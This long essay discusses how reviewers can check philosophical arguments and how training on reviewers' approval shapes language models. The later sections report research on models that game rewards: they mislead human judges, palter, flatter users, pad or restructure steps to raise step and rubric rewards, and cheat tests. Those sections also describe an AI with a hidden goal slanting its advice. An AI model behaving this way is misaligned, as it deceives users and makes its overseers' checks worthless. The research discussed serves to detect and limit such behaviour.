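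Flew's question about what would have to happen to disprove a claim is too demanding for most of philosophy. No event would show that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us, or that it isn't. But people can still argue against such claims by describing an imaginary counterexample, as Gettier did, finding a contradiction with something else the author believes, or offering a rival view that explains the same cases better. Flew also put his test more broadly, asking what the speaker "would regard as counting against" the claim. A reviewer of philosophy can use this version, as long as she accepts arguments as well as events.

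A reason can also count against a claim without refuting it. Basil Mitchell, who replied to Flew in the same symposium, thought that believers do let suffering count against God's love, though never decisively. Similarly, a philosopher can say that a survey result would make her less confident in her view without making her give it up. The reviewer should worry if such results accumulate and her confidence never drops.

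The philosopher R. M. Hare avoided the problem differently, by suggesting that religious statements express a general attitude to the world and don't assert anything. Flew answered in *Flew's Response to Hare* that an assertion must claim that things stand "thus and thus; and not otherwise". Even if Hare's suggestion works for religion, it doesn't help an author who has presented a conclusion as something her premises support.

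### The motte and the bailey

An author may also hold a strong conclusion and retreat to a weaker one only when challenged. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, compared this to a medieval castle with a stone tower, the motte, surrounded by pleasant but poorly defended land, the bailey. People preferred to live in the bailey, withdrew to the motte when attacked, and returned once the attackers gave up. In a motte and bailey doctrine, the bailey is an exciting claim that is hard to defend, and the motte is a duller, more defensible one.

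One of Shackel's examples is Michel Foucault, who wrote that "truth is already power" and called for a new politics of truth. Foucault also wrote that by "truth" he meant a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced the word "truth" throughout the passage with this definition, and the result was a set of rather ordinary remarks about the institutions that produce statements. Shackel wrote his paper as an attack, and Foucault's admirers may think the reading unfair, but many other kinds of writing also make striking claims that become ordinary once a key term is replaced with its definition.

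On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel explained that the motte and bailey is a doctrine, meaning a collection of claims. People often call it a fallacy, which is not quite right because a fallacy is a bad argument. The corresponding fallacy would be "motte, therefore bailey", but an author can exploit the doctrine without writing that inference. The shift between the claims doesn't have to involve an ambiguous word. Sometimes careful scholars defend the modest claim while others use the strong one.

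This explains why a step reviewer misses the problem. Suppose a paper based on Nozick's argument contains these three sentences, several pages apart:

- "Contact with reality is a very important part of a good life, so parents should limit the time their children spend in virtual worlds."
- "The argument requires only that some people value something besides experience."
- "Because reality matters so much, a society of contented machine users would be a tragedy."

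The author writes the middle sentence in reply to Weijers's finding that only 32% of people would stay out of the machine once their family and friends had machines of their own. The reply works as a defence of the claim about some people, since 32% is some people. A reviewer who has accepted that reality is very important can approve the advice to parents, and later the remark about tragedy. She won't find a contradiction either, because the strong claim implies the weak one. But the survey cast doubt on the strong claim, that reality is very important. The author's mistake is to defend the weak claim and then carry on as if the strong one had survived.

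Shackel says diagnosing a motte and bailey doctrine is "invariably fatal" to it. That seems too strong, because the doctrine's modest claim may be true and worth knowing. An author who retreats to that claim and stays there has responded well to criticism.

### Three versions of step 5

The experience machine argument's conclusion, "So something besides experience matters", is short enough for an author to strengthen or weaken easily.

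| Version | Conclusion | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Contact with reality matters more to a good life than pleasure does. | People who understand the choice prefer a more pleasant life in the machine, as 55% did on behalf of Boris. |
| Limited | Contact with reality is probably one of the things that make a person's life go well, but the surveys don't show how much it counts. | People prefer reality only out of habit, or what people value is no guide to what benefits them. |
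| Empty | Something besides experience may in some sense matter to some people. | Nothing |

The five steps don't support the strong version, because someone can refuse a machine without thinking that reality outweighs pleasure in general. In the limited version, "probably" expresses uncertainty and "one of the things" narrows the claim, but the claim still contradicts the view that only experience matters.

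In the empty version, each qualification rules out a different kind of objection. Because of "may", only proof that the claim is false could refute it. "In some sense" lets the author switch to a new meaning of "matter" whenever a critic refutes the old one, and "some people" means the claim needs to hold for only one person. Even a hedonist can agree with the conclusion, since money matters to her as a way of getting pleasure. Yet a step reviewer would have to score it close to 1, higher than both of the other versions.

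### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose an argument has ten steps, and a reviewer independently approves each with probability 0.9. The chance that she approves all ten is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

The author now weakens each step until its chance of approval is 0.99:

0.99¹⁰ = 0.90.

She has raised the chance of a clean review from 35% to 90% without finding any new evidence. If she wants only the reviewer's approval, or a trainer rewards her only for that, she should always do this.

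The method is reliable because if claim A implies claim B, then B is at least as probable as A. "Most people would refuse the machine" implies "some people would refuse the machine", so the second can't be the riskier premise. But a weaker premise also gives the conclusion less support, so the author has to weaken the conclusion too to get the inference approved.

Whether hedging benefits readers depends on how much the conclusion is worth to them and how much harm a mistake would do, and a reviewer who counts approved steps considers neither. Suppose the original conclusion is worth 10 units to a reader if all ten steps are right, and the hedged one is worth 2. If the chance of approval equals the chance of being right, and a failed argument is worth nothing, the reader can expect 3.5 units from the original argument and 1.8 from the hedged one. The hedged conclusion would need to be worth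 more than about 39% as much as the original to be the better choice. If acting on a mistaken conclusion would do serious harm, the hedged one could still be better.

The author could have kept the ten steps as they were and expressed her doubt in the conclusion. Her confidence need not be as low as 35%, because a conclusion can be true even when a step in the argument for it is wrong. Saying "I think this is somewhat more likely than not" about a claim that many people deny is more useful to a reader than expressing near certainty about a claim that hardly anyone denies.

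### Making the author commit herself

A reviewer can catch a motte and bailey by asking the author to write her conclusion once, in full, and copy that wording everywhere the text uses or defends it. Shackel did this with Foucault's definition of truth. With the limited version of step 5, the advice to parents becomes "contact with reality is probably one of the things that make a person's life go well, so parents should limit the time their children spend in virtual worlds". The inference now looks weak, because friendship and fun also make a life go well and children may find both in a game. The reply about "some people" also fails, because it doesn't defend the fixed wording. If the author thinks the survey requires a more modest conclusion, she can adopt one, but she has to use it everywhere.

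The reviewer can also ask what would lower the author's confidence, and by how much. The author might answer that she is 70% confident in the limited version, but would drop to 60% if people who had spent half their lives in the machine and half in reality showed no preference for reality when both were equally pleasant. An argument could also lower her confidence, such as a demonstration that people often value things that do them no good.

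Such figures let the reviewer test whether the author is being consistent. By the rules of probability, her present confidence must equal the average of the confidence she would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Suppose she thinks the survey is equally likely to go either way, and that a favourable result would take her from 70% to 80%. An unfavourable one must then take her down to 60%, because

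0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%.

If an author would accept a survey result that supports her conclusion but explain away one that contradicts it, the survey can't count against her conclusion, even if she never hedges. A reviewer who looks only for words like "may" and "perhaps" would miss this.

"Probably" can also hide how the conclusion compares with its rivals. An author might give 35% to the view that reality is one of several ingredients of well-being, 25% to the view that only experience matters, and 20% to the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants, with the rest divided among other theories. She thinks the first view is more likely than any other but still more likely false than true, and readers need to know both. If she can't defend the percentages, she can still rank the views by likelihood.

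Flew's "not otherwise" suggests that the reviewer should also ask the author to name a position that her conclusion excludes. The limited version, for example, excludes the view that only experience matters. An author who wants to avoid commitment could name a view that nobody holds, such as that nothing matters to anyone. To prevent this, the reviewer should find someone who holds the named position, or at least a text that defends it, and ask whether a person with that view could accept the conclusion as written. If so, the conclusion doesn't exclude that position.

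The case for these checks rests on logic, not on experiments with reviewers. They also detect only a lack of commitment, so a definite but false conclusion can pass all of them.

### Whether models' hedges match their accuracy

When the author is a language model, a reviewer might hope to learn from its past answers how much confidence each hedge warrants. If a model's answers containing "fairly certain" were right 80% of the time, she could read the phrase as 80%, even if people use it differently. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions. It measured how accurate each model's answers were when they contained a given phrase, then used these figures to predict the model's accuracy on new questions.

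Within one set of questions, the predictions were off by 8.17 percentage points on average. Applying the same figures to a different set raised the error to 17.73 points. The order of the phrases changed too, so a phrase that marked a model's more reliable answers in one subject could mark its less reliable answers in another. The models also rarely had a phrase for answers that were almost certainly wrong. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set had a common phrase that went with answers that were right less than 10% of the time.

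Those models included GPT-4o and others of its generation. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) covers 13 models, including newer ones, and 11 sets of questions. Liu and Cohan compared hedges with each model's internal confidence instead of its accuracy. They estimated this confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the original sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's phrases predicted its confidence with an average error of 0.11 on the same kind of question and 0.26 on other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its confidence was almost the same whichever phrase it used, which makes the prediction easier and the choice of phrase less informative.

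Most of the models seemed to rank their phrases fairly consistently across subjects. For several, this was largely because unhedged sentences ranked highest in every subject. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the correlation between one model's rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it chooses.

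Models may also fail to hedge when they should. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that 16 models often gave decisive answers even when their repeated answers disagreed. They scored how well the wording matched the model's confidence, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random wording gets about 0.5. With the best of four simple instructions to express uncertainty, the models' averages were between 0.50 and 0.62. More elaborate prompts that asked models to reflect on their own confidence improved scores by up to 61%.

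Part of the problem is how models choose hedging words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about matters such as floods, cancer and gambling. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. They generally picked the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again, but their choices did not reliably follow the size of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving them the relevant summary figures directly did not solve this. Most of the nine were small models, so the overall result may understate how well the largest ones do.

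All these tests used factual questions with known answers, or probabilities that the experimenters supplied. A reviewer can't measure how often a model's philosophical claims are true when it says "probably", and she can't rely on figures from other subjects, because such figures transferred badly. She can still ask the model the same philosophical question twenty times and count how often it reaches the same conclusion, which requires no answer key. This only measures how stable the model's view is, and that view could be consistently wrong.

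### Does precision create false confidence?

Some philosophers will object to stating probabilities at all. An author who writes "73%" seems to have measured something, but she may have chosen the figure because 70% looked too round. Readers may remember the number and forget the weak argument behind it. The same worry applies to models. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their own explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were.

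Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared numbers with hedges in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They converted the hedges into numbers using a small program trained on people's ratings of such phrases. The results below are for gpt-5-mini, which either stated a number or was instructed to hedge when unsure. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The other columns show how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

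| Question set | Error, hedges | Error, numbers | Right above wrong, hedges | Right above wrong, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 81% | 81% |
| NQ-Open | 0.21 | 0.32 | 60% | 74% |
| PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 67% | 79% |

On two of the three sets, the model's percentages were further from its real accuracy than its hedges were, which supports the objection. But on the same two sets, the percentages were clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These results come from one model answering factual questions, so they are only a hint about philosophy. They suggest that a reviewer should use a model's percentages to compare conclusions but not take any single percentage literally.

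An author who writes "probably" instead of giving a number still conveys a level of confidence, but readers interpret such words very differently. If she is worried about false precision, she can give a range, such as 55% to 75%, and say which step contributes most of the doubt. But a very wide range, such as 5% to 95%, commits her to hardly more than "may in some sense" does.

If the author can't say which of two views is more likely, she should conclude that the arguments don't settle the matter. This is a definite claim, because convinced hedonists and followers of Nozick would both reject it. To be consistent, she can't then advise parents as if she had shown that contact with reality matters.

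## What happens when a model is trained to have its steps approved?

An author who overlooks a consideration leaves a gap in one text, and her next text may err in the opposite direction. Training, however, shapes many texts at once. A model writes several arguments on a question, a reviewer scores their steps, and the trainer adjusts the model to write more like the arguments that scored well. After thousands of rounds, the model's texts share whatever features helped earlier texts win approval. If leaving out a certain kind of objection helped, the model will routinely leave it out, even though nobody asked for this and the model has no aim of deceiving anyone.

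### Choices that step review doesn't score

Step review leaves the author free to choose the frame, the considerations, the objections to answer and the strength of the wording.

Training can act on these choices because, in practice, a reviewer's verdict on a step depends on the rest of the text. If it didn't, every version would pass and earn the same reward, so training couldn't favor any of them. For example, step 3 of the experience machine argument claims that a wish for contact with reality best explains the refusals. That claim is easier to approve in a text that never mentions people who are already in the machine.

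Small differences in approval rates add up over repeated training. Suppose a model starts out using two frames equally often, and reviewers approve 90% of the texts with frame A and 85% of those with frame B. If each round trains the model to imitate the approved texts, the odds of frame A grow by a factor of 0.90/0.85, or about 6% a round. After 40 rounds, the model uses frame A about 91% of the time. A developer may also reward the model for users' ratings of the whole answer, and users can rate one frame higher even when the step scores are identical.

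### Forty versions of one argument

Suppose there are five ways to frame a question and eight ways to select the considerations. This gives 5 × 8 = 40 versions of an argument for the same conclusion, and suppose that every step in all 40 passes review. If each version has an independent 10% chance of persuading a careful reader, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 98.5%.

The versions wouldn't be independent, because those with the same frame would tend to succeed or fail together. If the 40 behaved like ten independent versions, the chance would be 65%, still far above 10%.

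Selection also reduces what a reader can learn from being persuaded. Suppose each version of an argument has a 30% chance of persuading her if its conclusion is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If she sees one version picked at random and finds it persuasive, she has evidence of 3 to 1 in favour of the conclusion, which should raise her confidence in it from 50% to 75%. But if training finds a persuasive version whenever one exists, it will find one for practically every true conclusion and for 98.5% of false ones. Being persuaded should then raise her confidence only from 50% to 50.4%, even if the text she reads is word for word the same.

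### Making the free choices at random

Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to limit harmful use of such choices in *Unexploitable search* (2025). They were worried about an AI with a hidden goal that chooses, among equally good answers, those that serve the goal. In their example, researchers ask an AI which experiments to run next. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. Pfau and Irving wanted the AI to choose among good answers at random, and designed a game to train it to do so:

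1. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some answers harmful.
2. Alice writes an answer without knowing the test.
3. If the test doesn't label her answer harmful, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can write an answer that scores about as well and passes his test.

If Alice always used the same frame, Bob could pick a test that flags it and then write an equally good answer in another frame. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose uniformly at random from the high-scoring answers. Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful answer has a harmless one near it with a similar score. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are harmless.

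In the comments on the post, a critic objected that half is a poor result, and that Bob could pick tests that flag harmless answers, which would push an honest Alice towards harmful ones. The reply was that harmful answers should be rare among the high-scoring ones, and that for many purposes it is enough to stop Alice from serving the same hidden goal across tasks. The critic preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a careful human would write. That requires people capable enough to imitate, and there may be none as models improve. Pfau and Irving left open whether their game works for players with limited computing power, and reported no experiments.

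In philosophy, a model trained this way would use each of the 40 versions equally often. That would remove a consistent slant, but the texts would still leave out considerations. In the earlier example of ten considerations, a text that includes each one with a probability of one half contains, on average, two of the four favourable ones and three of the six unfavourable ones, which would leave the reader at 33%. This is still too high, though much closer to the correct 20% than the 94% she would reach from the four favourable ones alone. She would also have to see several of the model's texts to benefit, because any single text might be slanted.

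The assumption about nearby harmless answers is doubtful here too. The obvious way to repair a misleading argument is to add what it left out, but if the reviewer multiplies step scores, every addition lowers the overall score. Unless the lower score counts as similar in the game, the complete text isn't among the answers that Alice draws from. A philosopher using the proposal would therefore need a score that already rewards completeness. Even then, none of the answers would include a consideration that neither player can think of.

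### Training on human approval

No one has trained a model on step approvals in philosophy and then looked for slanted framing or omissions. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which trainers reward a model for whole answers that people rate highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. A small model, Llama-2-7B, read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Human judges had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Training raised the judges' approval but barely changed the model's accuracy. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programming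 problems, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model invented evidence, but it also picked out real passages that favoured the wrong answer, and these were hard to dismiss even for judges who checked them against the story.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and blamed much of the effect on major bugs. The model that scored the answers wasn't given the story. The model that wrote them was given only the opening, which nearly 90% of the time didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer model to write the answers and let it reason first, training raised accuracy to about 70%. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on human judges. The original team replied that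 they had limited the scoring model's information on purpose, because real judges often don't have time to check a long text.

The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. But the flaw makes the experiment more like philosophy, where whoever scores the argument has no story to check it against. Even then, misleading arguments aren't inevitable. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose.

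Training for approval has also distorted a widely used product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", it answered, "That's incredibly powerful."

### Selective truths and weasel words

A misleading selection of true statements is harder to spot than flattery, which is easy to notice once someone looks for it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models mislead in this way before and after training on human feedback. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth.

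The main test had 1,200 scenarios in an online shop. A customer sees three products and their prices and asks the assistant about a feature, such as whether a television has a certain type of screen. The assistant has a table of features that the customer can't see, and some entries may be missing. Liang and colleagues compared two small Llama models with versions rewarded during training for pleasing customers immediately. Another language model judged whether each reply contained any of four faults. One was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. In their example, an adviser says that a fund has shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. Another was weasel words, which are vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases".

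The team repeated the comparison on scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and on political questions. Training increased every fault in every setting:

| Fault | Online shop | 100 assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |

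Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each fault reduced the value of customers' purchases, holding the other three constant. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, making paltering the most harmful of the four. The loss from unverified claims hardly changed, and weasel words no longer had a measurable effect.

The models didn't seem to lose track of the facts. Liang and colleagues compared the probability that a model privately gave a statement, which they read from its answers to multiple-choice questions, with whether the model asserted it. Their index of indifference to truth is

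1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the two. It is 0 when what a model claims depends entirely on what it believes and 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285.

The large increases come from the shop, where a customer's immediate satisfaction and the truth often conflict. The other two columns are probably a better guide to most uses. The faults are also hard to identify. When people labelled replies, agreement among them was 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance. The judging model matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. Both trained models were small and are now old.

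Step review would have prevented part of the damage. When the table didn't show whether a product had the feature, one of the models claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. A reviewer with the table could reject that claim at once, but would have no such reason to reject a true sentence about strong returns. If trainers penalised false and unsupported claims but still rewarded pleasing the customer, paltering would be one of the few ways left to please the customer. Nobody has tested whether models would then palter more.

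### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar argument about research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan to have AI systems do more and more of the research on making later AI systems safe. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is disastrously wrong, even if none of the AI systems is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

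The argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one. If trainers reward work that people approve of, a model will learn to avoid only the errors people notice. Reviewers will then miss the remaining errors in the finished research, because they have the same weaknesses as the people who gave the feedback. Experiments eventually corrected physicists' belief that light travels through a substance called the aether, but in safety research, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Mistakes in philosophy are usually less urgent, but experiments can seldom expose them.

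Review can reduce the number of errors but leave a larger share of subtle ones. Suppose a model's drafts contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Nine of each remain, so the total falls from 100 to 18, but the share of subtle errors rises from 10% to 50%. Training on the reviewers' verdicts repeats this filtering, and the next drafts contain fewer of the errors that reviewers know how to find.

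If people judge a task in systematically flawed ways, then by definition work they approve will contain errors they miss. We need evidence to know how many tasks are like this and how serious the errors are. Bowkis and colleagues cite current misbehaviour, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but people caught those cases. Philosophy has at least one clear example of systematically flawed judgment, since the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested chose differently when the same options were worded differently.

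Bowkis and colleagues consider debate between models and splitting a hard task into smaller ones, as step review does. They conclude that splitting helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they don't claim to know how often this is true. An inference in Nozick's argument is probably easier to judge than the whole argument, but numbering the steps doesn't make it easier to judge whether the argument leaves out something it should consider.

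### What step rewards can still do

Rewarding a model for approved steps gives it an incentive to stop inventing surveys and using "value" in two senses. Without step review, a misleading author could choose from far more than 40 versions, many of them with false premises. Removing the versions with false premises protects readers from believing those premises, even if it hardly changes the chance that some persuasive version exists.

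Checks would have to cut the 40 versions to six to get that chance below half. An omission check that required the author to address every important consideration would leave only one selection for each frame. Five versions would remain, with a 41% chance that at least one is persuasive. Trainers can reward a model for passing this check as well as for its steps. *MetaRubric* (2026) already does something similar for open-ended tasks by explicitly rewarding coverage of relevant content and support for it.

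But any scoring rule creates its own incentives. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports three ways in which models raised their step rewards without solving problems better. Some split simple operations into many steps, because the rule rewarded the share of correct steps. An argument with one bad step in five scores 80% under such a rule, and adding fifteen trivial steps raises it to 95%. Under another rule, models put a whole solution into a single step, so that one approval earned full marks. Others added a different problem at the end, and the reward model graded that one instead. An author who answers an easier question than the one asked does much the same thing.

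Zhang and colleagues saw models fill their solutions with repetition while the step reward rose and accuracy fell. They prevented this by tying each step's reward closely to the final outcome, which isn't possible when nobody knows the right conclusion.

### Learning the checklist

The easiest omission check to automate is a fixed checklist. A trainer could take the 16 considerations that Maya and Tom listed and reward the model for each one it mentions in its argument about the experience machine. The model might then learn to earn credit for two considerations without answering either, by writing, "Some people may refuse out of attachment to their present lives or concern for their dependents, but the central point remains."

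Experiments have found this kind of behaviour in models trained with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model can satisfy the listed criteria while its answers become less precise, relevant and concise, even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria about whether an answer contains something. The trained model met 42.5% of these, up from the original model's 27.6%, by writing longer answers with more claims. It could satisfy some safety criteria by adding a stock line about consulting a doctor.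 All the judges were language models, so the figures don't show how many people would have preferred the original answers.

A model that writes reviews can exploit a checklist too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for the share of human criticisms that its own criticisms matched, and it learned to write too many criticisms. The researchers switched to F1, which also penalises criticisms that don't match any human ones, but after longer training the model began repeating the same criticism. They then had to tell the judge to look for repetition.

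A stricter check would require the text to deal with each consideration at the step it affects. This would rule out the sentence about attachment and dependents, but considerations missing from the checklist would remain a problem. Each extra point gives a reviewer something else to reject. The model is rewarded for including a point only if it is on the checklist, and that reward makes up for the risk. The model may therefore leave out unlisted considerations more often than it did before training.

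Trainers can make the list of criteria harder to learn. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so the model can't rely on any one being scored. Over a long run, though, the model is still scored on every criterion on the list, and only on those. In philosophy it would be better to use many questions and have independent generators write a new list for each. A model could then do well only by anticipating what others would raise, which is close to what a conscientious author does. It would still learn to anticipate only what the generators raise. If they were language models that tended to miss the same things, the model would become good at covering the obvious considerations, but training wouldn't reward it for finding rarer ones.

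*Rubric Dropout* also includes a way to detect when a model is learning to please its judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers as the training judge. A constant gap between their grades may only mean that one judge is stricter, so the warning sign is a growing gap. A trainer could adapt this to omissions by asking philosophers from several traditions to write their own lists of what matters to the question, and never using those lists as a reward. If the model covers more of the rewarded lists over time but no more of the philosophers' lists, it is learning what the checkers look for without getting better at finding what matters.

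## How much confidence does a combined set of checks add?

A reviewer checking for all four failures has to choose the order of the checks, because one check can spoil another. After reading Nozick's five steps, for example, she can't list the considerations about well-being as if she hadn't read them.

### The order of the checks

A workable sequence has five stages:

1. The author and the reviewer agree on a neutral question and fix the wording of the conclusion.
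2. Several people or models list considerations without seeing the argument.
3. The reviewer judges the steps, with the merged list beside her.
4. An opponent chooses the objections that the author has to answer.
5. Other people answer reworded versions of the question, and the reviewer compares their conclusions with the author's.

The wording comes first because the later stages depend on it. An author who could still change her conclusion at stage 4 could escape an objection by quietly switching to a weaker claim. The lists come before step review so that the reviewer can compare step 3 with explanations that neither of them thought of. Step review takes little effort, so it comes before the opponent, who would otherwise waste time on an invalid inference that the author could fix in a minute. The comparison comes last because it needs a finished conclusion. The people answering the reworded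 questions can start on the first day, though, since they shouldn't see the argument. Nobody seems to have tested this order against others.

A late result can send the reviewer back:

| Late result | Where the reviewer returns |
|---|---|
| The opponent shows that the conclusion has two meanings | Stage 1, then every step that uses the ambiguous words |
| The opponent raises a serious point that is on nobody's list | Stage 2, with new people or models |
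| The author changes a premise to answer an objection | Stage 3, for that premise and every step that relies on it |
| A reworded question leads to a different conclusion | Stage 1 |

When the opponent raises a serious point that nobody listed, the people who wrote the lists may have missed others too, so it isn't enough for the author to answer that one.

Suppose an author uses the experience machine to argue that contact with reality matters a great deal to how well a person's life goes. At stage 2, the lists include the point that people may refuse the machine because they prefer the life they already have. At stage 3, the reviewer asks for the word "self-interested" in step 1 and notices that step 3 ignores this preference. The opponent raises the same objection at stage 4, and a critic with no position to defend adds that what people value may be poor evidence of what benefits them.

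The author answers the opponent by replacing the survey in step 2 with Rowland's, which compared two equally happy lives. The reviewer then returns to stage 3 to judge the new premise. At stage 5, the reviewer notes that people who compare two equally pleasant lives favour reality, but people who imagine leaving the machine divide almost evenly. Neither result supports the words "a great deal", so the reviewer returns to stage 1, and the author now claims only that contact with reality is probably one of the things that make a life go well. When the sequence ends, she still has no answer to the critic's objection, which is serious enough that readers need to know about it.

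### What a flag and a pass are worth

Most arguments will come out of such a sequence with some checks passed. To see what a pass is worth, suppose that 30% of arguments have a serious omission, and that a check performs as well as the more sensitive of the two working detectors that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes. It flags 36.9% of incomplete texts and 6.2% of complete ones. Out of 1,000 arguments, the results would be:

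| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious omission | 111 | 189 | 300 |
| No serious omission | 43 | 657 | 700 |
| Total | 154 | 846 | 1,000 |

Of the 154 flagged arguments, 111 have a serious omission, so a flag raises the probability from 30% to 72%. Of the 846 that pass, 189 have one, so a pass lowers it only to 22%:

(0.3 × 0.631) / (0.3 × 0.631 + 0.7 × 0.938) = 0.22

A pass adds little confidence because the check misses most omissions. If it caught 90% of them at the same false alarm rate, a pass would lower the probability of an omission to 4%.

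The 30% is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for philosophy. If 60% of arguments had a serious omission, an argument that passed would still have an even chance of having one. The detection rates are uncertain too. The 6.2% false-alarm rate is based on 7 of 112 complete notes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 12%. As that rate rises from 3% to 12%, the probability of a serious omission after a flag falls from 84% to 56%, while the probability after a pass stays between 22% and 24%.

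Changing the texts can make a larger difference. With the same detector's rates on notes from commercial products (85.1% and 44.2%), a flag would raise the probability from 30% to only 45%, and a pass would lower it to 10%. Philosophical arguments differ from medical notes far more than the two sets of notes differ from each other, so the 72% and 22% illustrate the method but don't estimate how well any check works in philosophy.

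### Checks that miss the same things

A reviewer might run several checks to make up for a weak one. If the checks had the same rates and were independent, passing two would lower the probability of an omission to 16%, and passing six would lower it to about 4%. The checks are independent only if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, and the same is true of false alarms.

Fox and colleagues' own two detectors don't seem to meet this condition. They ran both on incomplete notes from 112 consultations. Both flagged at least one note in 52 consultations, only one did in 32, and neither did in 28. If the detectors had been independent, neither would have flagged anything in about 17. Part of the difference may be because some consultations had more incomplete notes than others, which gave both detectors more chances to flag one. But both were nearly useless when another section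 of the note repeated the missing fact, so adding the second detector did little to catch those omissions.

The errors of the strongest language models overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The effective number of independent judges among n judges with average error correlation ρ is

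n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which for these three is 3 / 2.12, or 1.4.

The same correlation shows what a second pass could be worth. If each of two checks misses a share q of omissions, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q).

With q = 0.631 and ρ = 0.56, both checks miss 53% of omissions, compared with 40% if they were independent. If their false alarms are equally correlated, an argument that passes both checks still has a 20% chance of containing an omission. Passing the second check lowers that chance by about 2 percentage points, but the reduction would be about 6 points if the checks were independent.

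Agreement among many judges can therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a step reviewer does with an inference. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human readers 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap, and the nine models were worth about two independent votes.

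Adding a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models' errors correlate with those of decision models, a separate type of system. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Hossain and colleagues found more independence when they mixed strong and weak models. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. A reviewer therefore needs checks that can detect problems as well as differ from each other.

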